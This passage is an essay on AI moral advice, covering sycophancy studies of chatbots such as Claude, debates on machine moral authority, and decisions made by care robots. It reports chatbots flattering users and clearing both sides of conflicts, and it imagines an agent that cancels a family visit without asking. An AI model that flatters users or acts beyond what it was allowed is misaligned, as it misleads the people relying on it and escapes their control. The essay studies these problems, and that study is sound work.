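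Sycophancy doesn't always make decisions worse. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a measurably sycophantic model made more similar choices on average, and more accurate ones where there was a correct answer. Their choices converged less when the model was made more sycophantic. According to the study, the effects could be worse where people's identities are at stake. A quarrel about who has been the better child seems to be such a case.

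### What has improved

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its own model, Claude, from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which people asked what to do in their personal lives. An automatic grader judged Claude sycophantic in 9% of these, but in 25% of those about relationships. Often this meant agreeing that the other person was in the wrong, although Claude had only the user's account. Users also challenged Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which users challenged it, against 9% of those in which they did not.

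Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations for training. It then tested newer models by having them continue real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of this improvement came from the new training data, and a version of Claude graded the responses.

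Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, tested four chatbots in spring 2026 by giving each of them both sides of 1,000 Reddit conflicts. The chatbot saw one side at a time and had to answer whether the writer was in the wrong. If it cleared both writers, the researchers counted the pair as sycophantic. They tested the consumer apps that most people use and also the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use:

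| Chatbot | Both sides cleared, consumer app (%) | Both sides cleared, programming interface (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.9 | 11.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.3 | 22.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 43.0 | 82.3 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 44.6 | 20.4 |

For three of the four, a test through the programming interface would have made the app look much better than it was.

In one of these conflicts, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went to a sports bar without making dinner. The mother's version describes a much-needed night out with colleagues. A fair-minded reader who saw only one version might excuse its writer, so a machine that clears both may be responding to what each side chose to emphasise rather than flattering them. Either way, mother and child can each return to the argument with a verdict in their favour.

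Isley and colleagues came closer to isolating sycophancy by comparing a model's verdict on a user's own account with its verdict on a neutral third-person version. A score of 0.5 means the model doesn't favour the user on average, and a higher score means it blames the user less when the user is asking. GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored between 0.47 and 0.50, while the older Llama 4 Scout scored 0.56.

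The strongest of these models therefore seem to have largely stopped favouring users just because they are the ones asking. But the third-person version relied on the same post, so the test can't show what the other person would have added. If the daughter left out her brother's offer, a model with a perfect score would still judge him without knowing about it.

Developers can also overcorrect for sycophancy. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) proposes a training method against it and warns that a model trained to push back may criticise users who did nothing wrong. Such a model could fail a woman whose husband really does mistreat her, because she needs an adviser who can believe her.

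### Changing the tone without changing the verdict

Some measures of sycophancy penalise ordinary tact. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) counted comforting language, indirect suggestions and acceptance of the user's framing of a problem as signs of sycophancy. Models accepted the user's framing in 90% of replies, compared with 60% for people. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite Reddit comments to acknowledge the poster's point of view. The rewritten comments kept the same verdict in 97.9% of cases but scored as more sycophantic. Participants, including those who blamed the poster, thought posters would be more likely to listen to the rewritten versions.

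However, telling a model to be more considerate can change its judgement. Claude Sonnet 5's score rose from 0.47 to 0.56 with this instruction, but was 0.48 when the model wrote its answer first and then revised only the tone. An adviser that worked in these two steps could kindly tell the daughter that she has been unfair to her brother, if it had the facts to show it.

### Asking questions and imagining the other side

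The simplest way to get missing facts is to ask for them. A model could ask the daughter whether her brother has ever offered to help, and she might then remember his offer. Few studies test whether a model notices that something is missing, so little is known about how well this works. Questions also can't bring out what the user doesn't know. If the daughter doesn't know that their father has been keeping her brother away, she could answer every question honestly and the model still wouldn't find out.

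Cautious wording does little to make up for hearing only one side. In *What Did They Mean?* (2026), models interpreted ambiguous social situations, and 63 of their 72 responses used words such as "maybe" but still based the advice on one favoured interpretation. A model would be more useful if it said which missing fact would change its answer. For example, it could tell the daughter that her complaint is fair if her brother has refused to help, but not if she has turned down his help.

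A model can also describe how the other person probably sees the matter, which at least reminds the user that the other person has a view. But Zhang and colleagues cite 25 experiments in which asking people for their views improved understanding, but trying to imagine those views did not. A model that imagines the brother's view from his sister's description faces the same difficulty, and a fluent guess could make her feel that she no longer needs to ask him. In *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), an AI or a human mediator prepared 38 students for a simulated conflict with a roommate. One of the study's main measures was how prepared the students felt to understand the roommate, which may differ from how well they would understand a real one.

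### Remembering earlier conversations

Memory could help if the daughter had mentioned her brother's offer months earlier. Anthropic gives a similar example from a single conversation, in which a user asked whether their text messages were clingy. Opus 4.7 said they were not, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the chat.

Memory can also make a model more agreeable. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 people and gave models this material before asking for personal advice. A short profile of the user based on the chats increased agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 33% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so the effect is avoidable. The chats covered whatever participants normally used a chatbot for, so the study doesn't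 show how a model would respond to a record of the conflict itself.

Such a record would still come from one person. After a year of complaints, the model might have fifty stories about the brother, all from his sister, and treat the repetition as confirmation. It would also hold details of his health, debts or marriage that he never agreed to share and cannot correct. His sister can consent to the model remembering her own life, but much of what she tells it is about other people.

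### Hearing both people

The most direct remedy is to let the other person speak. Zhang and colleagues built ASIDE to help couples look back on an argument they had by text. The system replays the argument as a small pixel-art play and guesses what each person was thinking at each point. Each partner separately corrects the guesses about their own thoughts, then those about the other's. They watch the result together only after both have finished, and cards show where one partner misread the other, but ASIDE gives no verdict. One woman interviewed for the design had complained that when she and her partner consulted AI separately, they ended up with "two AIs analyzing the conflict", and her partner's AI had made the quarrel worse after hearing only his account.

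Ten couples tried the system and said it let them observe their argument from a shared position. The study was exploratory and included only couples who were willing to take part, so it can't show whether the method works better than simply talking. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) reports a controlled experiment that compared AI mediators with novice human ones. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion more and suggested more trade-offs. There was weaker evidence that they helped people find solutions that benefited both sides.

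Hearing both people exposes more private information than hearing one. Both must hand over their messages, and in ASIDE they also reveal thoughts they had kept out of the original argument. *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of an AI tool for couples in conflict, let partners move conversations they considered too private to their usual channels. This is a sensible protection, but it again leaves the tool with a partial account. Joint use also requires consent, which the daughter's brother might refuse, and it could be dangerous for someone who is afraid of the other person.

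### Friends and counsellors

Human advisers usually hear only one side too. A friend may side with the daughter out of loyalty, and a counsellor may never meet the brother. When Cheng and colleagues varied whether a response was labelled as coming from a person or an AI, approval changed people's judgements about as much when they believed a person had written it. Human advisers are also not always available. Only 22% of the people who asked Claude for guidance mentioned seeking support elsewhere, though others may have sought it without saying so.

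A friend has more chances than a model to discover a mistake. She may have known the brother for twenty years, or remember the weekend when he offered to take their father in. If she meets him at a birthday party, he can tell her his side, and she may have to explain why she told his sister that he was selfish. A counsellor can notice over several months that a client is the injured party in every story, and can suggest a session with the brother. A model that has only the sister's account has none of these chances. According to *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, people may also reach decisions with a chatbot that their clinicians never see and so cannot question.

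One advantage of a model over a friend is that researchers can give it both sides of a thousand quarrels and count how often it clears everyone, as Klem and Peters did. But users may not know the results, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often called the approving model "objective" or "fair". The more objective they thought their adviser was, the more its approval affected them. The daughter would probably discount a loyal friend's opinion of her brother, but she may not discount the same opinion from a machine.

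## Whether a machine's moral advice can carry weight, and who answers for it

Suppose one of the daughter's friends gave up a job to look after her own mother for six years. She says, "Take the post. You won't help him by resenting him." A colleague who has never looked after anyone and a language model both give the daughter the same advice. Most people would give the friend's advice more weight. Sparrow thinks they would be right, and that the model's advice cannot have this kind of weight.

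### Standing behind one's words

On this view, the friend has moral authority, which means that her moral advice carries weight because of the life and character behind it. Following Gaita, Sparrow says that such a person "has something to say" on a subject, while we may learn little from someone else who utters the same sentence. A sentiment that is profound when a moral exemplar expresses it can be banal when it is printed on a tea towel. The friend's life shows that she understands what is at stake, and she speaks seriously, knowing that others may hold her responsible for what she says.

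Some useful advice doesn't depend on the adviser's authority. Anybody can explain to Adam, the son in the life-support case, how to calculate the expected benefit of each option. But Sparrow thinks such advice often leaves people unmoved, and that the most valuable advice comes from someone who has faced a similar dilemma and can show how the choice may change the person who makes it. He adds that if moral truths worked like scientific ones, an ethics course could be a short handout telling students to be honest and not to harm people unnecessarily.

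Sparrow brings in faces and bodies because we use them to tell a wise adviser from a glib one. He relies on Wittgenstein, who held that we normally see a friend's grief in her face rather than infer it. We can call a feeling genuine only if we also know what a false show of it would be like. Sparrow argues that no amount of output could settle whether a machine really felt what it seemed to feel, so the distinction between real and pretended feeling doesn't apply to machines. He likewise argues that if nothing could distinguish a wise machine from one that only sounded wise, it makes no sense to call any machine wise or foolish.

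Sparrow's main example is remorse. Before we could say that a machine felt remorse, we would have to make sense of guilt blighting its life, or of pitying it for having become a wrongdoer. Sparrow asks what it would mean to say this of something that looked like a filing cabinet. The friend, by contrast, might lie awake for months if the daughter took her advice and the father died alone. Sparrow concludes that a machine can advise only as a book can. It may help the daughter think about her problem, but its advice carries no authority.

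### A tea towel, a veteran and a shy churchgoer

Gogoshin uses the same tea towel example to argue against him. Someone might read an important moral message on a tea towel, know nothing about who put it there or why, and still conclude that she should apply it to her own relationships. "You won't help him by resenting him" may seem true to the daughter wherever she reads it.

Gogoshin accepts that we tend to trust people's good will only when we see that they can feel remorse. Anticipating guilt steers us away from wrong acts, and feeling it punishes us for those we commit. Remorse may also be connected to empathy, which may be the source of moral knowledge and motivation. But all this concerns human morality, and a machine might have another way to detect what matters morally and act on it.

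That reply works well if remorse only serves to improve behaviour, because developers can correct a model by training it, but less well if remorse is also part of taking a wrong seriously as one's own. A friend who said "I've updated my advice" after the father's death would have learned something, but the daughter would think something was missing.

The ethicist Nikolaj Møller attacks the claim about bodies in Media Evolution's *On AI Moral Advisors for Sustainability* (2022). Readers often judge from a book alone that its author is wise or compassionate. A paralysed army veteran who speaks through a synthetic voice can still give advice based on his experience. So an adviser's authority needn't depend on a face or a tone of voice. But the author and the veteran both have lives. If the daughter were moved by a memoir about caring for a parent and then learned that the writer had invented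 the parent, she would probably trust its advice less.

Møller also imagines Henry, a devout Christian who stutters and is too shy to advise anyone outside his family. He has no air of authority, but his judgement on Christian morality is excellent, so people who learn this from his relatives have reason to follow his advice. Møller infers that good judgement is what matters, and suggests looking for it in people who have relevant experience and are free from distorting influences such as racial bias.

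A machine could perhaps show good judgement without the experience, but it would be difficult for anyone to know. Henry's family has watched him for years, and their shared religion gives them a rough idea of what good advice looks like. Sparrow denies that we can calculate reliability in ethics as we can in engineering. This seems too strong for clear cases, where an adviser who excused cruelty would quickly lose our trust. It is more plausible for the daughter's dilemma, because nobody has a list of correct answers to check an adviser's record against.

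### Checking the reasons

Much advice needs no authority because the listener can check it. A daughter deciding how to care for her father can weigh her brother's offer to take him in, whoever reminds her of it. This fits Moor's proposal to judge a machine's competence by its justifications. Authority matters more when the listener has to take the advice on trust. A friend can tell the daughter from experience that the guilt fades after the first year, but a model can only relay what other people have written about it. Their accounts may be more representative than one friend's. A book could collect them too, but comparing models to books underrates current models, which can also generate questions about her situation, such as whether her father tends to hide illness.

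People may not check the reasons, however. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, describe an experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 people. Each read advice for or against pushing the stranger in the Footbridge case, and then judged whether pushing him was right. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to "a moral advisor", and in half of the conditions they removed the argument and left only the recommendation. The table gives the percentage who judged that pushing was right:

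| Adviser and form of advice | Advised to push (%) | Advised not to push (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75 | 18 |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78 | 19 |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 |

The advice had a large effect, but including an argument made no significant difference. Participants who had followed the advice then rated it and its source from 0 to 6. When the advice included an argument, they gave ChatGPT less moral authority than the moral adviser (2.79 against 3.19), but found the same advice more plausible when they thought it came from ChatGPT (4.31 against 3.79). An adviser can therefore strongly influence people who give it little moral authority.

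Krügel and colleagues suggest that any advice gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, and that they find justifications for it afterwards. Their participants had nothing at stake and judged a case about strangers. The daughter has thought about her father for months, so she may be harder to sway, but she also has more reason to want a way out.

### What is lost by following good advice

Even if the model's advice were always good, philosophers would disagree about whether the daughter should believe that an act is right just because an adviser says so. They call forming a belief this way moral deference. In an example from the philosopher Alison Hills, Eleanor has begun to wonder whether eating meat is wrong. Instead of thinking it through, she asks a friend she knows to be reliable, and believes her when she says that it is wrong.

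Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, reviews several accounts of what might be wrong with deferring to others on moral questions. There may be no moral knowledge to pass on, or deference may damage a person's character. Another account is that we should try to gain moral understanding and use it in our judgements. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Moral Testimony* (2014) illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with someone who knows a physics formula but doesn't understand why it adds at one point instead of subtracting. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* describes Hills's view of moral understanding as a set of abilities, including giving and following moral explanations and drawing moral conclusions.

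Suppose the model recommends going abroad for one year instead of three, and the daughter agrees without understanding why this is better. When her brother asks why she thinks a year is fair to him, she can only repeat the recommendation. When her father breaks his wrist in the fourth month, she can't tell whether the reasons for staying abroad still hold, so she has to ask the model again.

Her action may also have less moral worth. According to *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony*, Hills and the philosopher Sarah McGrath both argue that deference is incompatible with morally worthy action. If the daughter flies home at Christmas because a model recommended it, her father gets the visit, but he would rather she had come because she was thinking of him. Hills describes a virtuous person as "her own moral compass", a phrase that *Becoming One's Own Moral Compass* takes up.

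A blog post, *testimony and moral understanding* (2013), grants that testimony gives us knowledge at best, but argues that this makes deference less than ideal, not bad. That seems right, especially when our mistakes would harm other people. A woman who ignored reliable advice about her father to work everything out for herself would be putting her own moral education ahead of his welfare.

None of this counts against machines in particular, because the daughter would lose as much by deferring to her friend. A model may even help her understand better than a friend would, since she can keep asking it why long after a friend would have lost patience. But explanation may not be enough, because neither a friend nor a machine can supply the daughter's own experience. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* objects that Hills's account can't explain why first-personal experience matters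 so much to moral understanding.

In *Rage Against the Authority Machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai argue that moral advice improves people's motivation by inspiring them to act well, not by telling them what to do, and that artificial advisers should be designed to work the same way. They also consider the risk of deskilling, in which people who rely on a machine's judgement lose some of their own.

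### How expert people think machines are

The authority of moral advice is the weight it deserves, but psychologists have mostly measured perceived moral expertise, or how good people think the advice is. In Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, 299 American adults rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above human ones when they didn't know the source. The human answers came from undergraduates, and a published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the result to style.

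Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, Kwame Anthony Appiah, a New York University philosopher who answers readers' dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than his. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas, and nuance was the only quality on which the ratings did not differ significantly.

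Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, tested whether people would accept such advice when they knew where it came from. They divided 642 people into three groups and gave them dilemmas from the same column. The first group saw no advice and said whether they would rather consult a human expert or an AI. They chose the AI for 27.4% of the dilemmas. The second group read both answers, labelled by source, and found the AI's more useful 46.8% of the time. The third group read both answers without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7% of the time.

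Meincke and colleagues acknowledge that part of the rise from 27.4% may come from the change of question, since people may find an answer useful and still prefer to consult a human. The comparison between labelled and unlabelled answers is cleaner, and it shows that people rated the same advice slightly lower when they knew a machine had written it.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus questions the whole method in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*. He sees no reason to trust the average opinion of crowd workers who read the answers quickly over the judgement of a philosopher who thought about them at length. In a smaller pilot study by Meincke and colleagues, academics and clergy with expertise in ethics chose the AI's answer 55.5% of the time. Only 11 of them chose between answers, too few to distinguish the result from an even split.

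High ratings can also hide faults that a reader of one answer wouldn't notice. A researcher named Maier told PsyPost, a psychology news site, that models favour inaction in moral dilemmas even more than people do, and that they have a systematic bias between answering yes and no, which people don't show. The daughter might therefore get different advice if she asked whether she should stay instead of whether she should go.

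Sparrow could accept all these results. In a blind comparison, readers know nothing about the adviser's life, which he thinks gives advice its authority. The comparison shows that a model can write an answer that readers judge as good as a columnist's. Most readers of the column know little about Appiah's life either, so newspaper advice may never have depended much on authority.

When people do know the source, many make the distinction themselves. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military decisions, participants often questioned a robot adviser's moral authority even when its advice matched their own view. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed more with justifications they believed a human had written, regardless of who wrote them.

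People's impressions of a model's morality are also correlated with features that have little to do with its advice. Liew, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors*, asked 758 people to imagine consulting a language model about a dilemma. Those who found it more likeable, intelligent or self-directed also thought it more capable of telling right from wrong. The survey can't show cause and effect, but a company that made its model more likeable might make it seem more moral without improving its advice.

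Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied agreement with a recommendation separately from agreement with the reasons for it. They measured the values of 121 people and showed each of them three AI advisers' replies to eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for an art residency. One adviser recommended what the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another made the same recommendation for a different reason. The third argued from the participant's values but recommended the opposite. Participants chose the third adviser most often, in 40% of cases, against roughly 30% for each of the others. They may have wanted an adviser who shared their values and could still show them something new.

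Participants in a study by Park and colleagues were less willing to let an adviser act for them than to consult one. When new tasks were described to them, they rejected all three advisers in 12% of cases if the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% if it would act on their behalf.

### Vouching for a machine

People have good reason for this reluctance if nobody will answer for what the machine does. Philosophers call this the responsibility gap. We can't sensibly blame the machine, and it may be unfair to blame its makers or users for an outcome they could neither foresee nor control.

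Sparrow et al. argue that the same gap affects what machines tell us. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that asserting something commits the speaker to being ready to defend it and to acting in keeping with it. A two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, but doesn't grab a favourite toy and run, hasn't grasped what the words mean. Brandom also imagines a parrot trained to squawk "That is red" at red things. A listener can use the squawk as evidence, like an instrument reading, but the parrot hasn't asserted anything and can't be asked to defend the squawk.

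On this account, a machine's outputs are like the squawks, and they can justify a belief only if a person vouches for them. This is the testimony gap. Someone who vouches for a machine and turns out to be wrong can't fulfil the duty by pointing to its output. Sparrow et al. think that communities can agree on who may vouch for which machines, but that such agreements only hide the gap, because people may always have to revise them.

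Current language models are not much like the parrot, because they can defend a claim and draw out its implications. Sparrow et al. anticipated part of this objection. They granted that ChatGPT could sometimes report that red things are coloured, but replied that it couldn't stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to stop. AI agents now act on their own outputs, so the point about stopping is much weaker, but the point about responsibility still holds.

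Vouching for a machine's advice is especially difficult in personal dilemmas. A pharmacist can vouch for a program that warns about drug interactions, because people can compare its warnings with what happens to patients. A company can test how often its model sides with the user. But nobody could check a verdict that this woman ought to leave this father. She can still vouch for the verdict herself if she examines the reasons and accepts them, because the claim is then her own and she can answer her brother when he challenges it.

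### Moral zombies

The philosopher Carissa Véliz gives a different explanation of why machines can't answer for themselves. Barrow (2022) summarises her argument in *Moral Zombies*. An algorithm is like a moral zombie, a creature that behaves exactly as a moral agent does but feels nothing. It might save a life without being glad or take one without regret. Véliz holds that moral agents must be able to act on their own reasons and values, and must be answerable to others. She argues that both depend on having experienced pleasure and pain. A moral zombie may step off someone's foot when asked, but it is following an instruction and doesn't recognise the person's pain as a reason to move.

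Barrow objects that nobody can observe sentience from outside, so we might be wrong about which machines lack it. Véliz replies that we can't prove that rocks aren't sentient either, and that the burden of proof lies with those who think they are. Barrow finds the comparison too easy because algorithms, unlike rocks, affect the world without a person directing each step.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, rejects Véliz's premise and argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, so a machine could have it in principle. The thesis distinguishes agents whose actions can be morally wrong from agents who can also bear responsibility for them. A machine that was an agent only in the first sense could do wrong without anyone being responsible, which would be a genuine responsibility gap. But Semler thinks existing systems are agents in neither sense, because they lack mental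 states and moral understanding.

Véliz and Semler therefore agree that today's machines can't take the blame. Semler adds that delegating moral decisions to them is wrong even when their outputs are accurate, because it turns what should be moral actions into mere behaviours. Suppose the daughter had an AI agent write to her father every Sunday in her name. The letters might be warmer and more regular than her own, but he would feel cheated if he found out, because he had wanted her attention. Semler's principle seems too strict for small matters, such as choosing between two birthday cards.

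Better machines might not remove this objection. Semler (2025) argues in *Moral Agents Unlike Us (Extended Abstract)* that even genuine artificial moral agents would differ from us in moral status and in feeling if they were not conscious. Relationships and responsibility can then be grounds for requiring a human to decide.

### When nobody chose the outcome

Suppose the daughter, now abroad, has an agent that manages her calendar and messages. Her father writes that she needn't bother with her visit in March, but he hopes she will insist on coming. That weekend is the anniversary of her mother's death. When a work meeting comes up for the same weekend, the agent accepts it, cancels her flight and sends him a cheerful reply. The daughter didn't decide to stay away, and the agent's developers knew nothing about her father.

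Sparrow holds that when a machine meets a situation its designers and users couldn't anticipate, either or both become responsible for whatever it does. This claim is so broad that it invites the same complaint of unfairness as the responsibility gap. It is easier to defend if each party answers for a choice it made. The daughter would be responsible for letting the agent cancel family visits without asking her, and the company for selling an agent that treated a visit to a widowed father like a dental appointment when it could have made the agent check first.

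Her father, however, probably wants to hear from her rather than find someone to blame, because he expected her to visit. A company can refund the flight, and a contract or a court can determine who pays for the damage, but nobody can apologise in her place. Telling him that the agent did it would explain what happened, but it might hurt him more.

She will have to answer to him whatever the agent does, so she has a reason to decide in advance what it may do. Sparrow thinks that if the moral stakes are high enough, this can be a strong reason not to use the machine at all. But here it would have been enough to tell the agent to ask her before changing anything that involved her father.

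## What follows for caregiving and assistive machines

The daughter can't so easily tell the robot in her father's living room to ask her first, because it is alone with him for most of the day and has to respond to what he says before anyone else hears it.

### What care robots decide

The care robots in use in 2026 do fairly simple jobs. Weirton Daily Times' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Robbie, a robot that rolls into a New Hampshire couple's living room several times a day and asks whether they want to exercise. ABC News (2026), which carried the same story, calls home robots that are both helpful and lifelike "still mostly a pipe dream", though some developers are getting closer. According to Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), a 1.2-metre robot in an Italian hospital can bring a patient a bottle of water, guide her to treatment or stand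 in for a doctor working remotely.

Some makers want their robots to provide company as well. Hitzemann reports in *Roboter gegen Einsamkeit?* (2026) that the Chinese manufacturer UBTECH is launching a humanoid robot, aimed especially at older people, that is supposed to recognise feelings, hold conversations and stay with people for years. Euronews' *How AI and robots provide companionship for people with Alzheimer’s* (2026) covers a similar use. What people want from a care robot also depends on whether they give or receive care. According to The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026), older people need robots to prevent falls, while their caregivers need help moving them.

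These jobs can involve moral choices, even though they don't look much like moral judgement. A robot that offers exercise has to respond somehow when the person refuses, as does a robot that prevents falls when a man with a bad hip insists on climbing a stepladder. A companion robot for a woman with Alzheimer's needs some response when she asks where her dead husband is. Somebody has chosen that response, even if only by leaving a default setting in place.

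The machine has roughly four options in such cases. It can obey the user. It can try to persuade him by giving reasons or asking again. It can notify someone else without requiring them to settle the matter. Or it can hand the decision to a person and do something safe until that person decides. The best option depends largely on who else is affected and whether the user can still speak for himself.

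### A competent man who risks only himself

In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2018), van Wynsberghe and Robbins imagine an elderly person at home who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine. Bringing the wine may contribute to bad health, but it is also what the user asked for. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what a good robot would do.

Defenders of machine ethics have given different answers to the question. Several appear in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), by Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, in which eight writers reply separately. The Andersons say that if the patient's doctor has asked to hear about heavy drinking, because it might indicate depression or interfere with medicines, the robot should contact the doctor and not bring the wine. The philosopher Erica Neely thinks the answer depends on what the robot is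 for. A robot that merely extends its owner's reach, like a grabbing stick, should bring the wine. A care robot should probably refuse, because its owner agreed to some interference by accepting a machine to look after his health. But Neely adds that patients may refuse treatment or withdraw from it, and that for a dying patient the pleasure may matter more than the harm. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, compare the robot to a relative, who would usually fetch the drink unless the person was already too drunk.

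Suppose the father's neighbour, who is competent and lives alone, asks for a fourth glass of wine. If the robot refuses, he may fetch it himself, with a bad hip and after three glasses, so refusing is not clearly the safe option. The robot can reasonably try to persuade him if it is brief and tells him something he may not know, such as that his new tablets react badly with alcohol. Repeating the warning three times would only put pressure on him. Notifying his doctor is fair if he agreed to it beforehand. The robot has little reason to hand the decision to someone else, since nobody has a better claim to make it than he does. It should therefore mention the tablets once and bring the wine, as long as he still understands the risk.

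Much the same answer holds when the stakes are higher. Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the replies, describes a patient whose illness has left her very weak but has not affected her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but her robot goes on feeding her without hurting her. Many people would think the robot wrongs her even though it is perfectly safe. It should stop feeding her and call a nurse at once, because someone needs to check whether she is depressed or in pain that a doctor could treat, and because she should not have to go through this with only a machine for company. When a decision is this serious and can't be undone, the robot should obey and also notify someone.

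A human carer might be entitled to go further than the robot in interfering with someone for his own good. Ho (2020), in *Reflection on the Moral Anthropomorphism of Robots*, rejects the assumption that the moral rules for people also apply to robots. Ho thinks robots should face stricter limits on such paternalism because they can't take part in personal relationships. A later paper, *Moral difference between humans and robots*, calls what robots lack "human-relative reason". It draws on P. F. Strawson's account of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which we feel towards others when we relate to them as people, and on T. M. Scanlon's view that blaming someone means changing one's relationship with him because of what he did.

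Suppose an old friend of the neighbour hides his bottle. He can be furious with her, she can explain herself, and they may soon be on good terms again. Her interference is part of a friendship in which he has probably interfered with her too. If the robot hides the bottle, he can be angry with it, but there is no friendship for the anger to change. This seems a good reason for a robot to interfere less than a friend would. It is less clear that it should interfere less than a night nurse who met him yesterday, since she has hardly any relationship with him either. Ho's argument doesn't count against the robot mentioning the tablets, because the neighbour still decides what to do. It also doesn't rule out interference that he asked for while sober.

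### A fall that the daughter asked to hear about

Suppose the father slips in the bathroom and tells the robot to say nothing. His case is harder because he had promised to tell his daughter about any serious fall.

Whether he needs medical help is separate from what his daughter is entitled to know. If he hit his head and takes blood thinners, the robot should get a nurse or doctor to examine him, which it can do without telling his daughter. If he only bruised his knee, he doesn't need a doctor, and the promise probably doesn't cover the fall. The decision is difficult when the fall was serious, he has had treatment, and he still wants to keep the fall from her.

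The robot can obey him and keep his confidence by saying nothing, but only until she phones and asks how he has been. If it then says he has been fine, it is lying to a woman who is relying on the answer to decide whether to stay abroad. If the robot normally messages her every evening to say that all is well, it can't keep sending that message either.

Persuasion is more likely to work here than it was with the wine, because the robot can appeal to something other than risk. It can remind the father of his promise and warn him that it won't lie if she asks. He may then decide to tell her himself, which would be better for both of them than having the robot tell her. If he still refuses, the robot can tell her that he would rather discuss his health himself. She will probably guess that something has happened, but he couldn't reasonably expect the robot to deceive her.

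Notifying her against his will is harder to justify. Her father's promise gives her a claim to the information, but that claim is against him, not the robot. He may also have spoken freely in front of the robot because he expected it to be discreet. *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (Zhong and Schmiedel, 2025) quotes a nursing home resident who was convinced that anything said to the robot would stay confidential. Handing the decision to someone else doesn't help much either, because the natural person to ask is the daughter, and asking her would reveal what her father wants to keep from her.

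The roboticist Alan Winfield, who also contributed to the replies, thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she fell, and get an answer in plain language. Most of this trouble could have been avoided if the father and daughter had both heard that answer on the day the robot arrived. The daughter would have known what the robot's silence meant, and the father could have objected or sent the robot back.

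### A wish that dementia has changed

An earlier agreement is a weaker guide when the person who made it has changed. Suppose a woman who gave up meat on principle fifty years ago now has dementia and no longer remembers her reasons. She sees another resident eating a ham sandwich and asks the robot to bring her one. It would do her no harm, and she would enjoy it.

The American legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Rebecca Dresser disagreed about a much graver case of this kind. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. He asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any life-threatening illness she developed once she had dementia. Dworkin distinguished people's experiential interests (having enjoyable experiences) from their critical interests (living the kind of life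 they think good). Margo could still enjoy a sandwich, but she could no longer form a view of her life as a whole. Dworkin concluded that doctors should follow her earlier view, since it was the only one available, even if she was happy and would die without treatment.

Dresser replied in 1995 that people who sign such documents usually know little about what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise their instructions once they find out. Many people also care less than Dworkin supposed about giving their lives a coherent shape. If someone's memory and personality change enough, we may doubt that she is still the person who signed, and then it is unclear why the signature should bind her. Dresser wanted carers to attend to what the patient's life is like for her now.

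Dworkin's view counts against bringing the sandwich, and Dresser's in favour. A robot with a value profile will act in line with one view or the other, even if its designers don't know about the dispute. If it recorded the woman's values before she fell ill and never updates them, it will keep refusing to bring the sandwich. If it keeps revising the profile in light of her reactions, as Misselhorn's moral avatar does, it will treat each lunch she enjoys as evidence that she doesn't mind meat, and fifty years of conviction may disappear from the profile within weeks. Dementia also comes on gradually, so there may be no particular day on which the robot should stop updating the profile.

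The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska takes a middle position. She argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, and not merely want them, long after they have lost the ability to plan their lives. It would then matter whether the woman has come to think that eating meat is all right or has forgotten that she ever objected. If she is horrified when somebody reminds her, she still holds her old value, but if she shrugs, she may have lost it.

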